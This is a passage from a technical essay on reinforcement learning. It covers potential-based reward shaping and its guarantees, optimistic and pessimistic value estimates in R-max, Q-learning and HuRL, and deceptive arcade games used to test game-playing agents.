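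A designer who knew V* would not need learning, so the practical advice is to approximate it. Ng and colleagues did this on a square grid where the agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite corner and each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal advanced about 0.8 squares per step. They therefore set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8.

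In another version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. For an agent that had completed n of the five stages, Ng and colleagues estimated the remaining share of the journey as (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where subtracting 0.5 treats the agent as halfway through its current stage. The potential is the negative of this share multiplied by t, an estimate of the total number of steps. Picking up a flag raises the potential, much as a bonus for each flag would. But the agent would earn nothing lasting by looping through the same places, because the potential depends on how many flags it has, and it cannot collect the same flag twice.

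### Why other bonuses come without a guarantee

The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, the policy that is optimal with F added is suboptimal for the task. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP.

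The proof constructs a task in which shaping changes which action is best. Suppose first that F depends on the action, so that two actions leading from the same state to the same next state receive added rewards that differ by d. Let both actions lead to that next state with certainty, and let the task's own reward be d/2 higher for the action with the smaller added reward. That action is better for the task, but the other is better by d/2 under the shaped reward.

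Now suppose that F depends only on the two states. Consider a task with an end state e, where Φ(e) = 0. A direct move from s to e would have to add γ × 0 − Φ(s), so the only possible choice of potential is Φ(s) = −F(s,e). If F is not potential-based, this choice must fail for some other move, say from u to v. The agent in u can then have two routes to e:

- The direct route adds F(u,e), which is −Φ(u).
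- The route through v adds F(u,v) + γF(v,e), which is F(u,v) − γΦ(v).

The second amount exceeds the first by Δ = F(u,v) − γΦ(v) + Φ(u), which is not zero because the potential failed for this move. Let the task pay Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better for the task by Δ/2, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under the shaped reward. If Δ is negative, both preferences are reversed. Either way, the shaped reward selects the wrong route. (If v is u itself, the detour consists of waiting in u, and a similar comparison applies.)

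For example, the fixed bonus in the corridor leaves the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 0.9, even though it cannot come from a potential when γ is below 1. A potential would need Φ(0) = 0, because walking into the wall earns no bonus, and Φ(1) = 0, because moving from cell 1 to cell 0 earns none either. Moving from cell 0 to cell 1 would then also earn no bonus, but it earns 1.

Now suppose the corridor has a shortcut that takes the agent from cell 1 straight to the goal for a reward of 9.5. Walking through cell 2 is worth 9, so the shortcut is better. With a bonus of 1 for each move to the right, the shortcut is worth 10.5 and walking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9. The agent now prefers the worse route because it earns the bonus twice.

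A designer who knows the transition probabilities has more freedom in choosing a bonus. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that in a task that never ends, a bonus whose average is the same for every action in every state cannot change the optimal policy, even if its value varies with the outcome. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* likewise claim that the potential-based form is unique only for the case where the transitions can be arbitrary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that preserves the optimal policies with added rewards that cannot be written in potential-based form.

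None of this contradicts the converse, which concerns bonuses that must be safe in every possible task. But reinforcement learning is mostly useful when the designer does not know the transition probabilities, which makes it hard to check a bonus that is safe only for certain transitions. A potential-based bonus does not need this check because it is safe for any transitions.

### What happens when a run ends

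The cancellation in the proof leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which vanishes only if the run never ends or the last potential is zero. Grześ showed that overlooking this term can change the optimal policy even when F has the prescribed form.

In his example, an agent chooses between two goals, and entering either one ends the run. The first goal is worth 0 and the second 100. The potential is 0 at the agent's current state, 1,000 at the first goal and 10 at the second. The shaped reward is therefore 1000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the worthless goal earns more whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

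At γ = 0.9, the agent gains 900 by entering the first goal. If the run continued with shaping and the agent stayed there forever, each further step would add 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100. The discounted sum of these penalties would be −900, which would cancel the gain. The gain of 9 for entering the second goal would be cancelled in the same way. Because the run ends at the goal, the agent never receives these penalties. In the discounted case, Ng and colleagues avoided this problem by treating runs as endless, with the shaping reward applying in every state.

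A single goal can cause the same problem when γ is below 1, because the leftover term also depends on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. If the goal in the corridor has a potential of −20 and every other cell has a potential of 0, then at γ = 0.9 entering the goal gives a reward of 10 − 18 = −8, so the agent does better by pacing forever for a reward of 0. Grześ showed that, without discounting, equal potentials at all the goals are harmless in tasks where every run ends at a goal, because the leftover term is then the same for every run.

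In general, Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at any state that ends a run. In the example with two goals, the added reward on entry is then 0 for both, so the agent chooses the one worth 100. He had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero, but found that this only moves the problem back a step, because the leftover term then contains the potential of the state before the goal.

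The rule also covers runs that stop at a time limit. The same state may end one run and come in the middle of another, and it needs a potential of zero only when it comes last. For example, let the potential be minus the bicycle's distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 1, a fixed number of steps and a start 1,000 metres from the goal. An agent that is 600 metres closer by the last step has earned 600 in shaping rewards, and setting the final potential to zero adds another 400. An agent that has circled the starting point receives about 1,000 at the last step. Both totals are 1,000, so the shaping favours neither agent, although the circling agent gets its largest shaping reward at the end without having made progress towards the goal.

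For γ = 1, Ng and colleagues also assumed that every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually, after which no reward is available. The corridor violates this assumption because an agent can pace in it forever. The theorem also assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the state. Potentials that change over time or depend on actions need separate treatment.

With several agents, a Nash equilibrium takes the place of the optimal policy. It is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, even if each agent has its own potential, and that no other form of shaping is guaranteed to do so. The potential at the end of the run matters here too. Grześ considered a two-agent game in which agent 1's first choice either leads to a safe ending worth 9 or gives both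 agents a second choice, worth 10 if they choose alike and −10 if they do not. No equilibrium leads to the −10, because agent 1 could have taken the safe ending. But a large enough potential at that final state creates a new equilibrium in which both agents go there.

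## R-max, an explorer that needs an optimistic potential

The theorem of Ng and colleagues puts no limit on how inaccurate a potential may be, but a limit applies with R-max, an algorithm that explores by assuming the best about every action it has not tried often enough. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) combined R-max with shaping, and its guarantee required the potential to be at least the optimal value in every state. Such a potential corresponds to an admissible heuristic in A* search.

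### How R-max explores

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, introduced the algorithm. It is model-based: where Q-learning keeps only estimates of returns, R-max builds a model of the transitions and rewards and plans with it. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, give a version for discounted tasks, which runs as follows:

1. Mark every pair of a state and an action as unknown. In the model, let every unknown pair pay the highest possible reward, Rmax, and lead to an imaginary state that pays Rmax at every step forever. An unknown pair is then worth Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ).
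2. Compute the optimal policy for the model and take the action it recommends.
3. If the pair is still unknown, record the reward and the next state.
4. When the agent has tried a pair m times, mark it as known, and replace the imaginary figures with the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state. Then plan again.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, Rmax is 10 and Vmax is 100, although no policy can earn more than 10. An unknown action therefore looks better than anything the agent has learned about, so the agent tries it. The agent always follows the best policy for its model, and it explores because of the model's errors, since the algorithm has no separate rule for when to explore.

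Brafman and Tennenholtz showed that this policy either is close to optimal or leads to efficient learning. Write V_M for values in the model and π for the policy that is optimal there. The known parts of the model are nearly accurate and the unknown parts are too generous, so, up to a small error,

V_M^π(s) = V_M*(s) ≥ V*(s).

If π is unlikely to reach an unknown pair soon, its real return is close to V_M^π(s), so it can't be far below V*(s), the highest return any policy can achieve. If π is likely to reach an unknown pair soon, the agent will probably gain a new observation. It needs only m observations of each pair, so it can't go on learning forever.

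Brafman and Tennenholtz proved their result for average reward in games against an opponent. An MDP is the special case where the opponent has no choice. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009), Strehl, Li and Littman study discounted tasks and count the steps at which the agent's policy falls more than ε short of the optimal value. With probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee does not limit when these steps occur or how far short of the optimal value the policy falls.

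The polynomial bound can still be large. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which comes to 32 billion steps for the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for tasks that arise in practice.

Some of the waste can be avoided without any knowledge of the task. R-max ignores its observations of a state-action pair until it has m of them. Rao and Whiteson describe a single state with two actions, one of which always pays 0 and the other Rmax. R-max chooses between them at random until it has tried one of them m times. Their algorithm, V-MAX, averages the n results so far with m − n imaginary results of the maximum possible value. If m = 5, Rmax = 10 and γ = 0.9, trying the action that pays 0 once lowers its value from 100 to 98, and the agent chooses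 the other action from then on. V-MAX has the same worst-case bound as R-max and earned substantially more reward in their experiments.

### Replacing the maximum with an estimate

V-MAX still starts with the same value for every action. If the corridor continued to the left of cell 0 for another 100 empty cells, an R-max agent would explore all of them, even when it already knew the way to the goal, because from each one the next unknown action would look better than going back.

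A designer who knows where the goal is can prevent this by giving each unknown pair its own estimate instead of Vmax. An estimate based on the distance to the goal would value a step right from cell 0 at 8.1 and a step left at about 6.56. The agent would go right and never enter the empty cells. Asmuth and colleagues wanted to reduce what they called experience complexity, the number of trials an agent needs to find near-optimal behaviour.

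The danger is an estimate that is too low. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. It knows that one is worth 5 but doesn't know that the other is worth 10.

- If the estimate for the unknown action is 4, the agent takes the known action every time. It never collects the observations that would correct the 4, and it loses 5 at every choice.
- If the estimate is 12, the agent tries the unknown action m times, learns that it is worth 10 and keeps taking it.
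- If the estimate is 7, the agent also tries the action and keeps it, although 7 is too low and therefore inadmissible.

As in A*, an inadmissible estimate does harm only if it makes the best option look worse than some other option. Admissibility rules this out without requiring the designer to know what the other options are worth. In the proof, admissibility preserves the inequality V_M*(s) ≥ V*(s), which an estimate of 4 breaks.

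An optimistic estimate can also reduce the agent's reward. If the unknown action were truly worth 3, an estimate of 12 would make the agent take it m times and lose 2 each time. With m = 5, the agent would lose 10 in total and then stop making the mistake. With an estimate of 4 for an action worth 10, the agent loses the same amount after two choices and continues to lose reward.

Strehl and colleagues showed how much a good estimate can reduce the bound for R-max. Let U(s,a) be an admissible estimate for action a in state s, so that U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a). The original bound counts every state-action pair, but the refined bound counts only those for which U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε. The other pairs drop out because the estimate for the best action never falls much below V*(s), so the agent never chooses an action whose estimate is clearly lower. With accurate estimates and one best action in each state,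 the count falls from S × A to S. An admissible heuristic saves work in A* in the same way, by ruling out nodes before the search expands them.

### Learning an admissible potential

A designer may not know enough to write down an admissible potential. In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2009) let the agent compute one using the free-space assumption from robot navigation. The agent keeps a second model of the task with no walls, where every action has its intended effect. It solves this easier task and uses the resulting values as the potential for R-max.

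They state that ignoring obstacles and accidents always gives values at least as high as the true ones. This is true for a maze in which each step is penalised, because a slip can only take the agent to a neighbouring square that it could have chosen to enter. The claim fails when an action usually does nothing but occasionally yields a large reward, because a model that contains only the usual outcome will undervalue that action.

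The agent also updates the free-space model as it learns where the walls are, which makes the potential more accurate but can make it inadmissible. A few unlucky slips in a row may make a good action look bad, and R-max may then stop trying it. In Grześ and Kudenko's remedy, the agent waits until a set number of episodes have passed without a new pair becoming known. It then adds imaginary successes to every pair with fewer than m observations, bringing each total up to m. If m is 5 and the agent has tried an action twice, it adds three successes. The potential rises again, and if it had been too low, the agent resumes exploring.

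They tested the method in a maze where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and slipped to either side with probability 0.1. Each move cost 0.01 and reaching the goal paid 1. They compared four learners over 30 runs of 1,500 episodes each:

- Plain R-max collected the least reward.
- R-max with the shaping of Asmuth and colleagues did much better. Its potential was the goal reward minus the cost of travelling to the goal in a straight line, with an allowance for slips.
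- R-max with the original free-space potential did about as well as that from roughly the 50th episode onwards.
- R-max with the updated free-space potential did best.

All four earned reward at the same rate by the end, so the potentials affected how efficiently they learned but not the final policy. The experiment used m = 5, far fewer observations than the proofs require, so it shows that the method worked in one maze but doesn't show that the theoretical guarantee held there.

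### Grześ's weaker condition

Grześ later argued that the potential need not be admissible at all. His argument treats an unknown state as the end of a run, because the planner looks no further once it reaches one. Suppose a planned run first reaches an unknown state s_N after N steps. Without shaping, its return is the sum of the discounted rewards on the way plus γᴺVmax. With shaping, the potentials in between cancel as usual, and the total becomes

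(rewards on the way) + γᴺVmax + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the known states along the way cancel out, so they don't affect where the agent explores. Only Φ(s_N) does, by raising or lowering the attraction of an unknown state. If the unknown states had a potential of zero, the shaping would have no effect on exploration, however informative it was elsewhere. Since Vmax is at least as high as any true value, adding a non-negative number keeps the estimate optimistic. Grześ's sufficient conditions are therefore that Φ is at least 0 at every unknown state and exactly 0 at known states that end a run, with any value allowed elsewhere. He attributed the stricter requirement of Asmuth and colleagues to an extra γᴺVmax in their formula for the shaped return.

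The two conditions apply to different uses of the potential. When the potential replaces Vmax, as in the example with two actions, an estimate of 4 for an action worth 10 stops the agent from trying it. The same estimate is harmless when it is added to Vmax. If Vmax is 20, the agent values the unknown action at 24 and tries it.

The weaker condition also reduces exploration less. In Grześ's version every unknown state is worth at least Vmax, so the potential can change the order in which the agent explores but can't make it skip a region. In the long corridor, the agent might try the cells near the goal first, but it would still visit the 100 empty ones. The weaker condition is reasonable when an admissible potential is hard to find, which is Grześ's reason for wanting it.

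### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The direction of the error also matters for Q-learning, even though Q-learning has no built-in optimism. This is because adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as changing Q-learning's initial estimates, as Wiewiora proved.

Suppose learner A receives the shaping reward and starts with the estimates Q₀(s,a), while learner B receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). The claim is that, given the same experiences, B's estimates always equal A's plus Φ(s).

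This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true when both learners take action a in state s, receive the task reward r and arrive in s′. Each one moves its estimate by the learning rate times an error, which is the new evidence minus the old estimate. For A, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

where Q stands for A's estimates and the maximum is over the next action a′. For B, it is

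r + γ max [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can be taken out of the maximum, which makes the two errors identical. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and by induction the difference between the estimates remains Φ(s) after every update.

The learners also behave alike. Within a state, B's estimates exceed A's by the same amount for every action, so any rule that looks only at the differences between actions gives both learners the same probabilities. Wiewiora notes that almost all the usual rules are of this kind, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and doing so except for an occasional random move. (At the end of a run both learners count the future as 0, so the errors match only if the final potential is 0, which is Grześ's rule for states that end a run.)

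If a learner stores its estimates in a table, the designer can therefore use the potential as the starting values and leave the rewards unchanged. Wiewiora recommends this as the simpler method. Any guidance that a potential-based reward gives such a learner could also come from different starting values.

The equivalence also shows that a potential can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still keep an agent from finding it. In the corridor, a potential of minus the distance to the goal amounts, by Wiewiora's result, to starting with estimates of −3, −2 and −1 in cells 0, 1 and 2, where the optimal values are 8.1, 9 and 10. The crude Q-learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. If its first move is into the wall, the estimate for that move rises from −3 to 0.9 × −3 = −2.7. Walking into the wall now looks better than going right, which is still at −3, so the agent does it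 again. Each repeat moves the estimate closer to 0, so the agent never tries going right.

A wrong first choice in cell 1 or cell 2 traps the agent in the same way, so it reaches the goal in only one case out of eight, although it would always get there without shaping. The shaping misleads the search even though the potential points towards the goal everywhere.

With the optimal values 8.1, 9 and 10 as the potential, a move into the wall lowers the estimate for that move from 8.1 to 7.29, and the agent does not repeat it. The agent makes at most one wrong move in each cell. Optimistic starting values generally work this way, because a disappointing result makes the untried actions look better by comparison. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on how long a learner takes to find a goal. That time can grow exponentially with the size of the task if the starting values are too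 low, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and the task has no randomness.

### Heuristic-guided learning, where pessimism helps

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) reach the opposite requirement in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, HuRL, is motivated by a weakness in shaping. If the potential equaled V*, looking one step ahead would be enough to act optimally. But a learner given the shaped reward keeps the original discount factor, so it still tries to work out consequences far into the future.

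HuRL therefore lowers the discount factor as well. The designer supplies an estimate Φ(s) of the optimal value, which Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then solves a modified task with

reward r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s′) and discount factor λγ.

At λ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, it faces the original task. In between, it relies on the estimate for part of the distant future and on its own experience for the rest. If the horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, then with γ = 0.99, a λ of 0.95 shortens it from 100 steps to about 17. The agent needs less data to learn over a shorter horizon, and λ rises towards 1 as it gains experience.

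The drawback is that the optimal policy can change while λ is below 1. Suppose the agent can move to state A or state B. Its next move then ends the run and can earn 10 from A or 5 from B. In the modified task, moving to A is worth γ[(1 − λ)Φ(A) + 10λ] and moving to B is worth γ[(1 − λ)Φ(B) + 5λ].

| Φ(A), true value 10 | Φ(B), true value 5 | When the agent prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | only if λ is above 2/7, about 0.29 |
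| 10 | 2 | always |
| 4 | 5 | only if λ is above 1/6, about 0.17 |

An R-max agent that valued B at 12 would go there m times, find that it was worth 5 and stop. A HuRL agent with λ fixed at 0.2 would keep going to B forever, because the 12 is part of the reward it is trying to maximize and experience cannot correct it.

The last row of the table shows that a low estimate in the wrong place can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall into regret, which comes from solving the modified task imperfectly, and bias, which comes from solving the modified task instead of the original. Their upper bound on the bias grows with two kinds of error: estimates that are too low in states the optimal policy visits, and estimates that are too high in states the agent's own policy visits. The second kind is hard for a designer to control, because the agent's policy changes as it learns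 and might visit any state. If the estimates are pessimistic everywhere, that part of the bound disappears, and they need to be accurate only along the optimal policy's path.

Pessimism suits estimates made from recorded data. If the data cover what a good policy does and little else, a pessimistic method gives good estimates there and low ones elsewhere, so the agent has no reason to head for states missing from the data.

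### Improvable and consistent estimates

Simply being too low is not quite the condition that Cheng and colleagues need, since the estimates must also fit together. They call an estimate improvable if, in every state,

Φ(s) ≤ max E[r + γΦ(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions and E is the average over next states. In other words, every state has at least one action that does as well as the state's own estimate promises. The true values of any fixed policy satisfy this, because the policy's own actions deliver exactly what the values promise. An improvable estimate never exceeds V*: an agent that takes such an action in every state earns at least Φ(s) in the long run, and no policy can earn more than V*(s).

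Consistency in A* required h(u) ≤ c(u,v) + h(v) on every link. With Φ = −h, rewards equal to minus the costs and γ = 1, this becomes Φ(u) ≥ r + Φ(v) on every link, or

Φ(s) ≥ max [r + Φ(s′)].

Consistency and improvability are the same inequality in opposite directions. An estimate is consistent if no action does better than it, which implies that the estimate is optimistic. It is improvable if some action does at least as well, which implies that it is pessimistic. When γ is below 1, only V* satisfies both conditions, because together they form the Bellman equation.

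An improvable estimate may still be a bad one. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a chain of ten states, with a small reward nearby on the left and a better outcome on the right, past an early penalty. When they used the values of a short-sighted policy as the estimate, with λ = 0.5, the agent did not find the optimal policy. It did when they used the values of a random policy, because those values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal values, even though the random policy earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted one. Both estimates are improvable because each consists of the true values of some policy.

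Their experiments support the shorter horizon more directly than they support pessimism. They used five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each method, and built on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. On an arm-reaching task with a penalty of 1 per step until the arm reached its target, soft actor-critic struggled with and without potential-based shaping, while HuRL learned much faster using a distance-based estimate. On the other four tasks, the estimates came from ordinary regression on recorded returns, with no deliberate pessimism. HuRL was faster there too, but the gain on one task was minor, and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. On a hopping robot, the best λ was about 0.95, and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98, which suggests that the shorter horizon caused the gain.

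Adding the potential-based reward to soft actor-critic gave worse results than adding nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the change in reward scale, to which such algorithms are very sensitive. Wiewiora's equivalence would not have predicted this result, because his proof covers learners that update a table of separate estimates, and soft actor-critic uses neural networks.

### Which errors experience can correct

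Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate depends on what the algorithm does with the estimate after gathering data. R-max discards an estimate once it has m observations, so an overestimate lasts only until the agent has tested it, but an underestimate can last forever because the agent never tests it. HuRL keeps rewarding the agent according to the estimate for as long as λ is below 1, so testing does not remove an overestimate. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that inadmissible heuristics are desirable for learning a policy is therefore too broad, since R-max also learns a policy and an inadmissible estimate can stop it from ever finding the best action.

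| Algorithm | If the value estimate is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| A* | expands extra nodes | may return a longer path |
| R-max, estimate in place of Vmax | makes extra trials | may never try the best action |
| R-max, potential added to Vmax | makes extra trials | no harm if the potential is at least 0 |
| Q-learning, always taking the highest estimate | makes extra trials | may repeat a poor action forever |
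| HuRL with λ below 1 | may prefer a worse state however much it learns | harmful mainly on the optimal policy's path |

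## Deceptive video games

A task's reward can lead an agent away from the optimal policy even when the designer has added no shaping reward. In the games Anderson and colleagues built, the score is the task reward, so an agent that scores badly has failed to find a better policy.

The games run on General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a platform for small arcade games with a yearly competition for game-playing programs. Many competitors are planners, which have 40 milliseconds before each move to try out sequences of actions in a simulator of the game. All the games offer the same six actions and have levels of similar size, but some are easy for almost every planner and others are nearly impossible. Anderson and colleagues wanted to know what besides size makes a game hard for a particular program.

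*General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (Anderson, 2020) describes a precedent from a *Super Mario* competition, in which one program did very well by using A* to find an efficient path to the right-hand side of the screen. The competition then added levels that trapped any program that only tried to go right.

### Three traps

Anderson and colleagues took assumptions that help a program in most games and built games where those assumptions are wrong. They called these traps the greed trap, the smoothness trap and the generality trap.

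The greed trap catches agents that consider only the near future. In *DeceptiCoins*, the agent starts between two paths that each lead to an exit that wins the game. One path has a few coins close by, and the other has more coins further away. A wall closes behind the agent once it enters either path, so it can't go back.

The smoothness trap affects agents that assume good solutions lie close to other good solutions. In the first level of *DeceptiZelda*, the agent can earn 1 point for picking up a key and 1 point for leaving by a nearby door. Another door is worth 10 points, but it lies beyond a corridor of moving spiders, where most sequences of moves end in death. Suppose a planner rates each route by its average score in random simulated runs. If one run in 32 survives the corridor, that route averages about 0.3 points. If half the runs reach the nearby door, that route averages 1 point.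 The planner then chooses the nearby door, although careful play in the corridor would earn at least 10 points.

The generality trap deceives agents that form general rules from experience. In *WaferThinMints*, each of the first nine mints gives the player a point, but the tenth is fatal. An agent that learns from the first nine that mints are worth eating will therefore eat the tenth and die.

### What a short-sighted planner misses

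A simplified version of *DeceptiCoins* shows how the greed trap works. The left path gives a single reward of 2 immediately, while the right path gives its first reward, 5, at the sixth step. A planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and counts any later reward as 0.

| Steps ahead | Sequences of six possible actions | Value of left path | Value of right path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216 | 2 | 0 | left |
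| 5 | 7,776 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 6 | 46,656 | 2 | 5 | right |

The planner that looks three steps ahead values the left path correctly but values the right path at 0 instead of 5. This underestimate corresponds to an inadmissible heuristic and keeps the planner away from the better route, as the high estimate at node A does in the four-node graph.

The planner would go right if it valued the unseen steps at anything above 2. An estimate of 3 would be enough, even though it is still too low and therefore inadmissible. But optimistic estimates are riskier here than in A*, which can always return to another open node. If the right path were really worth only 1, the planner would find this out after the wall had closed.

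Anderson and colleagues pointed out that unlimited computing power would make this deception impossible. Looking six steps ahead is enough in the simplified game, but in a larger level with the better reward 20 steps away, there would be about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of moves. A well-written program could skip most of them because many lead to the same position, but it still has only 40 milliseconds per move. The same level can therefore trap one planner and not another, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that a game's difficulty depends partly on which program plays it.

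A low discount factor can also make an agent choose the left path, for a different reason. The reward on the right comes five moves after the reward on the left, so it is worth 5γ⁵, which is less than the left reward of 2 when γ is below about 0.83. An agent with γ = 0.8 that goes left has found the optimal policy for its discounted return, but discounting has changed which policy is optimal, because the game's score is not discounted.

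The generality trap involves the opposite error. After nine mints, the rule overvalues the tenth. A planner that simulates eating the tenth mint learns that it is fatal and avoids it, much as A* corrects an underestimated cost by expanding the node. The error does harm when the agent follows the rule and eats the mint without checking.

### Deception in evolutionary search

The term "deception" was already common in research on genetic algorithms, which keep the best of a population of candidate solutions and recombine them. David Goldberg and Darrell Whitley, among others, studied problems in which the parts of a solution that look best on average do not belong to the best solution. For example, suppose a string of four binary digits scores one point for each 0, except that 1111 scores 5. The best string is 1111, but strings that begin with 0 average 2.5 points and those that begin with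 1 average 2.125. The same pattern holds at every other position, so selection tends to favour 0000, which scores 4.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley later studied a maze in which getting closer to the goal leads into dead ends, like the corridor where greedy best-first search fails. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning usually settle on poor solutions there, according to *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025). Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores closeness to the goal and rates each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours found so far. *BEACON* (2024) reports that a novelty-seeking method did substantially better than a search that followed the reward in a maze with a deliberately deceptive reward. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses deceptive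 mazes to compare novelty search with later methods that look for solutions both varied and good. But novelty search assumes that exploration helps, and Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a designer could build a game that punishes it.

### An experiment with 36 planners

In their first experiment, Anderson and colleagues ran 36 agents from the GVGAI competitions on eleven levels. Each agent played each level 10 times, for 360 plays per level. They called a play "rational" if it reached a score or took a route that an agent falling for the trap would normally miss.

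| Level | What counted as rational | Rational plays out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| *DeceptiCoins* 1 | taking the path with more coins | 116 |
| *DeceptiCoins* 2 | winning with at least 5 points | 79 |
| *DeceptiCoins* 3 | winning with at least 10 points | 138 |
| *DeceptiZelda* 1 | winning with at least 10 points | 4 |
| *DeceptiZelda* 2 | collecting the coins beyond the spiders and returning to the exit | 13 |
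| *SisterSaviour* | scoring 20 points | 14 |
| *Butterflies* | winning with more than 30 points | 158 |
| *Flower* | scoring at least 30 points | 133 |
| *Invest* | investing points without losing the game | 124 |
| *WaferThinMints* 1 | eating nine mints and surviving until time runs out | 235 |
| *WaferThinMints* 2 | eating nine mints and then leaving by the exit | 48 |

*SisterSaviour* was almost as hard as *DeceptiZelda*. The player finds three hostages guarded by scorpions and earns 2 points for killing a hostage or 1 for rescuing one. Rescuing all three earns 3 points fewer than killing them, but gives the player the power to defeat scorpions, which are worth 14 points each. A player who kills the hostages never gets this power and loses the game.

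Most agents handled the first level of *WaferThinMints*. Anderson and colleagues expected this, because a tree search simulates the effects of each action and doesn't need a general rule about mints. Two agents, bladerunner and AtheneAI, failed in all 10 plays although they did fairly well elsewhere, which suggests that they relied on such a rule. The second level adds an exit that wins the game, and the number of agents with at least one rational play fell from 26 to 8. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop to a greed trap, since most agents preferred to win at once rather than collect more points first.

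That explanation depends on what the agents were trying to achieve. As Anderson explains in his thesis, the GVGAI competition ranks agents by wins and uses the score only to break ties. An agent built for the competition would lose little by leaving the mints and heading for the exit, or by taking the nearby door in *DeceptiZelda*. Some of the "irrational" behavior on these levels may have been good play for a slightly different task. *SisterSaviour* is better evidence of deception, because an agent that kills the hostages loses the game as well as the points.

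No agent avoided every trap. The top-ranked agent, IceLab, had at least one rational play on eight of the eleven levels, although it had never finished above tenth in the official competition. Some regular leaders of the competition did worse than usual. Anderson and colleagues saw this as support for their argument that sophisticated agents make more assumptions, which gives a designer more to exploit.

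*Butterflies* seemed to fit this argument particularly well. The player wins by catching every butterfly, for 2 points each, but butterflies that reach a cocoon produce more butterflies. Catching them all quickly therefore wins the game with a low score, and a player can earn much more by guarding the last cocoon and waiting. Greedy Search, a simple agent that ranked 33rd overall, played this game rationally in 9 of its 10 plays, while IceLab did so in only 2.

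But Greedy Search may not have waited on purpose. An agent that is slow at catching butterflies also lets them multiply, so the final score doesn't show whether the waiting was deliberate. The gap also almost disappeared in a second experiment, in which Anderson and colleagues reported 20 plays per level for each of 25 agents. Greedy Search was rational in 10 of its 20 plays of *Butterflies* and IceLab in 9. IceLab's results on *Invest* changed even more, from rational in 10 of 10 plays to 2 of 20, so either its behaviour was very unstable or one of the tables contains an error.

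The results for the hardest levels were more stable. In the second experiment, only 10 and 14 of the 500 plays per level were rational on the two levels of *DeceptiZelda*, and 32 on *SisterSaviour*. Anderson and colleagues noted that genetic algorithms did better than most other methods on *DeceptiZelda*, but only two of the five genetic agents had any rational plays there.

### How a learning agent fell into the traps

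Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested whether the games would also mislead an agent that learns by playing. They used A2C, then a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a neural network to choose actions from the screen image without using a simulator. For each level, they trained five agents from different random starting points for five million frames. In early trials with 20 million frames, the agents usually settled on a policy within two million, so longer training of the same kind would probably not have changed much.

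Bontrager and colleagues used three sizes of the same *DeceptiCoins* choice. The agents learned to take the better path on the two smaller levels, though more slowly on the second. On the third they settled on the worse path and scored 2 points on average, compared with 4 for the best of six planners also tested. An agent that moves at random is likely to take the worse path, because it starts next to it and, once on it, can only continue to the exit. It therefore gets little practice on the better path. In videos, the agent moved back and forth at the start as if to collect all the coins, but it hadn't learned that taking the nearest one would shut it in.

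In *Flower*, the agents eventually got worse as they learned. A flower is worth 0 points as a seed and up to 10 when fully grown, and after the player collects a flower and moves away, a new seed starts to grow. At first the agents were clumsy, which gave the flowers time to grow, and their scores rose as they learned where the flowers were. Then they found a circuit through all the flowers and followed it faster and faster, until the flowers no longer had time to grow and the scores dropped.

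Collecting flowers faster can lower an agent's score. Suppose a simpler flower is worth nothing for the first nine steps after it is collected and 10 points from the tenth step on. An agent that returns every 12 steps earns 10 points each time. If it shortens its circuit to 8 steps, it earns nothing, and the value it learned for collecting a flower on the 12-step circuit is no longer correct.

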